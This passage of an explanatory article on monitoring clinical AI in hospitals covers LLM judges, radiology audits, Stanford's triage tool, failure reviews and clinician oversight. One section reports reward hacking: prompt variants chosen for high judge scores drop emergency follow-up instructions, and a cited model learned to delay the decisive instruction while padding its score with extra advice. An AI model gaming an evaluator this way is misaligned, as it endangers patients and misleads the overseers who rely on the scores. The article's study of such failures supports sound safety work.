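Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend treating every update to the underlying model as a new judge, even if the product keeps its name. The hospital can check whether the judge has changed by running the new version on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled and seeing whether the scores change. But a judge can pass this test and still do badly on new kinds of patients, so clinicians also have to label fresh cases. They can plot their disagreements with the judge on a cumulative sum chart, though a rise wouldn't show whether the judge, the AI or the mix of patients caused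 it.

### When the rubric leaves out the harm

Abou Mrad and colleagues use an example to show the limits of calibration. Suppose a drafting tool writes a note that omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item about follow-up instructions, the judge can agree with clinicians on every item and still pass the note.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses the scores to improve the tool. A team that tries 50 versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score may choose one that drops follow-up instructions to make room for content that earns points on the rubric, so the score rises as the notes become more dangerous. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of medical consultations in which a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice.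 They therefore want clinicians who don't know the judge's scores to compare each new version with the old one on cases the developer has never used. Their paper is a perspective whose proposals still need testing, and one author co-founded a clinical AI company, but the argument for a separate test is convincing.

A judge's errors matter more in the live pathway, where it can block or revise an output before anyone reads it. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise hospitals to sample what such a judge rejects as well as what it accepts. If the judge in the earlier example blocked every message it flagged, it would block 60 of every 1,000 messages, and 29 of those 60 would be correct. One of the 29 might tell a patient to go to hospital, and clinicians who read only the accepted messages would never see it. The hospital also couldn't calculate the judge's specificity.

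### What clinicians still have to do

In such an arrangement, clinicians write the rubric and add to it when they discover a harm it doesn't cover. They label the cases used for calibration and decide how many missed errors are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. They also need to keep reading random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs without seeing the judge's verdict.

The judge can help clinicians find many more errors without reading more outputs. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 390 are wrong, and clinicians have time to read 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 39 of the wrong outputs. If the same judge as before flags 600 outputs, and clinicians read all of those plus a random 400 of the others, they would see about 315 of the wrong outputs.

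The 400 unflagged outputs add only about three errors to that total, but they are the only evidence of what the judge misses. Three errors in 400 imply about 70 among the 9,400 unflagged outputs. Even if the clinicians recognise every error they read, the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 205, so the hospital would need to pool several months of these checks to know whether the judge was still working.

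## What happens in a hospital when an indicator signals a problem?

After a routine software upgrade to the mammography system at one breast-screening site, an AI began flagging nearly half of all examinations for recall, three times as many as before. The AI had not changed. The clinical team noticed the jump, and an analysis traced it to differences in the contrast and processing of the new images. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the recall rate back to what clinicians expected, and the AI still detected a high share of the cancers.

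This case appears in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for hospital departments in Britain. It ended well partly because a large rise in recalls is hard to overlook. If the upgrade had made the AI flag too few women, the workload would have fallen, and the first sign of trouble might have been cancers that appeared between screenings. Departments therefore have to check deliberately for a drop in flags.

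### What radiology departments should record and audit

Since October 2024, British law has required providers to keep a register of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. It must list the company, brand name, current version, and the years of first installation and of the current version's introduction. The guidance suggests adding other medical AI too. Such a register would not have explained the jump in recalls, because the hospital had upgraded the mammography system, not the AI. A department should therefore also log changes to its scanners and image-processing software. The guidance urges particular vigilance after such changes.

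Under the guidance, each department should make one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director. Staff should audit the AI's outputs against laboratory results or the patient's eventual outcome where they can, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or later scans. They should also track how often clinicians and the AI disagree, whether results differ between scanners, whether the mix of patients has changed, and whether the AI is leading to more follow-up scans.

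The guidance gives the example of an audit of an AI that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The AI first runs in "shadow mode", in which clinicians can't see its results, so their reports are independent of it. Staff compare the AI's results with the clinicians' reports and ask an expert to settle the disagreements. They repeat the audit once the AI is in live use. If the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department might review the affected cases and watch all pneumothorax results more closely until it finds the cause.

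That rise could be chance if the audits are small. With 100 X-rays in each audit, an increase from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but with 500 in each, an increase from 15 to 40 almost certainly would not be. The protocol also counts an X-ray as correctly negative when the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, so it misses any pneumothorax that both overlooked. The Royal College of Radiologists argues that departments don't need to establish the truth in every case if they only want to detect change and always use the same method. That is reasonable in shadow mode, but in live use radiologists may start to follow the AI, and disagreement would then fall even if the AI had become worse.

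If an AI error injures or nearly injures a patient, or affects their diagnosis or treatment, staff should report it through the hospital's incident system and to the national regulator's Yellow Card scheme, regardless of what the vendor does. They should also discuss AI errors at the department's regular learning meetings and share audit results with other hospitals. The college keeps a registry that shows which hospitals use the same product.

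### A warning from a surgical triage tool

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general framework at Stanford Health Care in California. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The plans cover system integrity (whether the software runs and gets its data), performance (whether its outputs are right) and impact (whether anyone benefits).

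One of Stanford's systems reads the records of patients due for surgery the next day. It recommends which of them are medically complex enough to be looked after jointly by their surgeons and a hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in hospital care. A hospitalist then accepts or rejects each recommendation, and can give a reason for rejecting it. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's results, and *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform it runs on. The last column of the table is less certain than the rest because it comes from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework.

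| | What Stanford measures for the surgical tool | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Errors and response times | Engineers |
| Performance | Hospitalists' yes or no answers | Data scientists and informaticists |
| Impact | Share of confirmed patients whom the hospitalists go on to see (50%) | Analysts and the managers who own the service |

Before launch, the team wanted at least 90% agreement with a reference standard, which consisted of the answers two senior physicians and a medical student had agreed on when they reviewed 232 past cases together. The chosen model agreed with it in 96% of cases. In live use, from September 2025 to February 2026, the tool agreed with the hospitalists 79% of the time. The share of unsuitable patients it correctly left out fell from at least 95% to 74%.

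The reference standard had changed too, so the decline may be less serious than it looks. In live use, the tool was scored against one busy doctor's answer. In the 232 past cases, doctors' routine decisions had matched the agreed answer only 75% of the time, so even a perfect tool would have agreed with those decisions only 75% of the time. The doctors had also missed 45% of the eligible patients.

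Wang and colleagues reviewed the charts to determine whether the hospitalist or the tool had been right. In 19 cases with written feedback, the hospitalist wanted to see a patient the tool had ruled out.

| Cause of the apparent miss | Cases |
|---|---|
| The tool's eligibility criteria were incomplete | 7 |
| The doctor misjudged the case or chose the wrong answer on the form | 6 |
| A complication arose after the triage | 2 |
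| The notes from before surgery were incomplete | 2 |
| The model misapplied its criteria | 2 |

The opposite disagreement was far more common. Hospitalists rejected 203 patients whom the tool had flagged, most often because they didn't consider the patient complex enough. The reviewers sampled 30 of the "not complex enough" cases and found that the doctor had overlooked clear criteria in 12. Other rejections revealed gaps in the tool's instructions, such as a missing rule to exclude patients who would go to intensive care after surgery.

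A team that looks only at the agreement rate might replace the model when the cause lies elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues advise safety staff to consider several explanations for a warning sign, including changes in the data, a confusing interface, heavy workload and poor training. Staff should then judge the problem's severity by how widespread and persistent it is and how much it affects patients.

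The chart review also has weaknesses. People involved in the study reviewed their own tool, and they examined only disagreements. Hospitalists had given feedback on only 17% of the 6,193 cases. Of the 19 apparent misses in that feedback, 11 were real. If doctors recognised only 55% of the eligible patients whom the tool missed, as in their earlier routine work, the tool probably missed about 20 eligible patients among the cases with feedback.

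Thresholds also have to suit the task. Another Stanford tool searches for infections after surgery, and its target is for reviewers to confirm an infection in only 10% of flagged patients. It deliberately flags patients broadly, so many false alarms are acceptable. If hospitalists confirmed only 10% of the surgical tool's flags, they would be wasting most of their time.

### Who can restrict a system, and who checks the fix?

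A hospital can often respond without switching the AI off, by changing a threshold, adding a rule, excluding some patients or reorganising the work around the AI. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes a model that picks out primary care patients who may have narrowed arteries in their legs. The clinic asks those patients about symptoms, and their doctor can refer them for a test. According to OwnYourAI, a review found that some steps in this process had missed their thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients then had the necessary examinations. A more accurate model might have made no difference if patients were being flagged but not tested.

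In an emergency, someone has to be able to stop the system immediately. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from a company that sells risk-management software, recommends that the technical owner and the clinician responsible for safety each be able to disable a model without waiting for a committee. Before the model returns to use, the hospital should have evidence that it has fixed the cause, a successful trial in shadow mode and the clinician's approval. This advice is sensible, but a hospital also needs a plan for working without the AI while it is off.

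IHI, an American organisation that works to improve healthcare, reports that some providers make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. This brings the right skills together, but one of the three must have the final say.

Stanford can check a fix by rerunning a set of cases with known answers. Shah and colleagues do this whenever the underlying language model changes, and they periodically extract some of the records again to check that the data still arrive correctly. They also add clinicians' feedback to the test cases. This feedback can be wrong, as it was with the surgical tool, where eight of the 19 apparent misses weren't real misses. Someone should check the feedback first, or the hospital will change the AI until it repeats the doctors' mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't change the tool's instructions during their evaluation, so their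 results can't show whether the changes they propose would work.

Many hospitals have much looser arrangements. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions used improvised methods. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier, so the hospital started with yearly checks of its AI. The problem may start with the products, since a review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

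Monitoring also costs money. Scientific American quotes Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and lead author on the paper about Stanford's platform, asking whether AI is viable if it makes care 20% more expensive. Stanford can build its own tools and employ people to watch them, but a small hospital probably can't and may have to rely on the vendor or share the work with others.

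### Learning from a single failure

A monthly rate can show that something is wrong, but not why one patient nearly received a dangerous drug. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a complication or death and discuss how to prevent another. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI failures and near misses. A clinician would report the event, staff would secure the evidence, and a group of clinicians, safety staff and computer specialists would review it. The group would then assign a remedy to a named person and set a deadline.

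One of the five illustrative cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. A new patient's records give a dose of 10 mg but no frequency, and her pill bottle is labeled "daily". When asked about a refill, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recommends 10 mg every day, which could kill her.

The reviewers describe each failure in four steps. In this case, the trigger is the incomplete record and misleading label. The mechanism is that the AI relied on the label and missed a well-known hazard. The effect on care is a dangerous recommendation that a doctor might accept. The remedies include a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

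The group can reconstruct the event only if the hospital has kept the evidence.

| Evidence to preserve | What it could settle in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| The input, including the records the AI used | Whether the AI had any sign that the dose was weekly |
| The full output | Whether it warned the doctor or asked for a check |
| The model version and settings | Whether a later version makes the same mistake |
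| The interface | Whether the doctor could see a warning on the screen |
| Logs of what the user did | Whether the doctor read, changed or accepted the advice |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly, because a vendor may update the model within weeks and the same question may then produce a different answer. Mui and colleagues expect a busy clinician only to report what happened, leaving investigators to look for the technical details. If the logs are missing, the review should still go ahead and treat their absence as a problem for the hospital to fix.

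The reviews are meant to be free of blame but still lead to action, so the group in charge should be independent of the AI's developers and vendor, report to the hospital's patient safety committee, and have explicit authority to assign remedies. Without that authority, a review could explain the failure well but lead to no changes.

No hospital has yet tested this proposal prospectively. Two reviewers classified the five cases identically on all four steps, but both were authors of the paper and the cases were invented. Reviewers will probably disagree more about real events, where records are incomplete and colleagues remember what happened differently.

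One hospital may see a rare failure only once. In August, Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, had opened its reporting network to errors and risks involving AI. Pooled reports could show that five hospitals have each had the same seemingly isolated problem with one product. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how often the product worked correctly or how many failures went unreported. A product may also have many reports because it has more users or because its users are more conscientious about reporting problems.

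### How much goes unreported?

Good figures on unreported AI incidents are scarce, but Stanford's experience suggests that clinicians report only a small share of the errors they encounter. Stanford's platform has a chat window where clinicians can ask questions about a patient's record. Only about 5% of users rated the answers, and two-thirds of those ratings were positive.

The team separately used software to check a sample of 719 AI-written summaries against the patients' records. The software found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record contradicted or didn't support, and half of the summaries contained at least two. If the sample was typical, clinicians received about 16,600 such claims in 12 weeks.

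Many of those claims may have been trivial, and the software itself can make mistakes. In an earlier pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, people's roles or the overall plan of care. A doctor could reasonably ignore some of these. But she can't report an error she hasn't noticed, and a positive rating doesn't mean she compared the summary with the record.

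Asking a simple yes-or-no question seems to have limited benefit. Stanford encouraged hospitalists to answer one for every case they reviewed. Although 14 of the 16 hospitalists took part, five in six triaged patients had no recorded answer.

Mui and colleagues point out a related bias, which is that staff are more likely to report a near miss as an AI problem if they realise that AI was involved. A pharmacist who stops a wrong prescription may not know that software suggested it. Hospitals could reduce this bias by marking AI-generated content in the record and including a question about AI on every incident form.

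### Is the clinician at the bedside a reliable safeguard?

Regulators and international bodies often recommend that a clinician review and approve an AI's output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. In its example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI marks it as probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

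A doctor may accept a recommendation because rejecting it takes longer and exposes her to more legal risk, and an override log would not show that reason. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment described the same legal pressure.

A commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen is more hopeful about human oversight. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, a clinician's judgement can protect patients under four conditions:

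- she knows how the system works and where it fails;
- she has time to assess its outputs;
- she has the authority to challenge them;
- she can intervene in practice.

Van de Sande and his co-authors agree with the other side that having a clinician involved is not enough, and they want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage from buying an AI to retiring it. The two sides disagree about whether hospitals can meet those conditions in ordinary care.

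The experiments with AI-drafted messages and mammograms support the critics, and clinicians' attention may fade further when errors are rare. But these experiments tested clinicians under particular circumstances, so they don't rule out that some arrangement would work.

The sepsis simulation gives some support to the four conditions. The physicians had enough time and the authority to refuse the AI's dose, and they stopped most of the unsafe doses. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians also stopped many safe ones. Knowledge alone seems insufficient, since faulty advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI.

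The four conditions are a plausible list of what a clinician needs to catch errors, but none of these experiments varied them separately or tested them together on a ward. A hospital that can't provide one of them has good reason to expect more missed errors. Meeting all four would not show that its clinicians catch enough errors.

Time is likely to be the hardest condition to meet, because hospitals often buy AI to save it. Suppose a doctor approves 60 AI-written messages a day and needs two minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in total. If her schedule allows only 20 minutes, the hospital can give her more time, send her fewer messages, or accept that she will skim most of them. If it accepts skimming, it should not count her approval as a safeguard when it decides whether the AI is safe to use.
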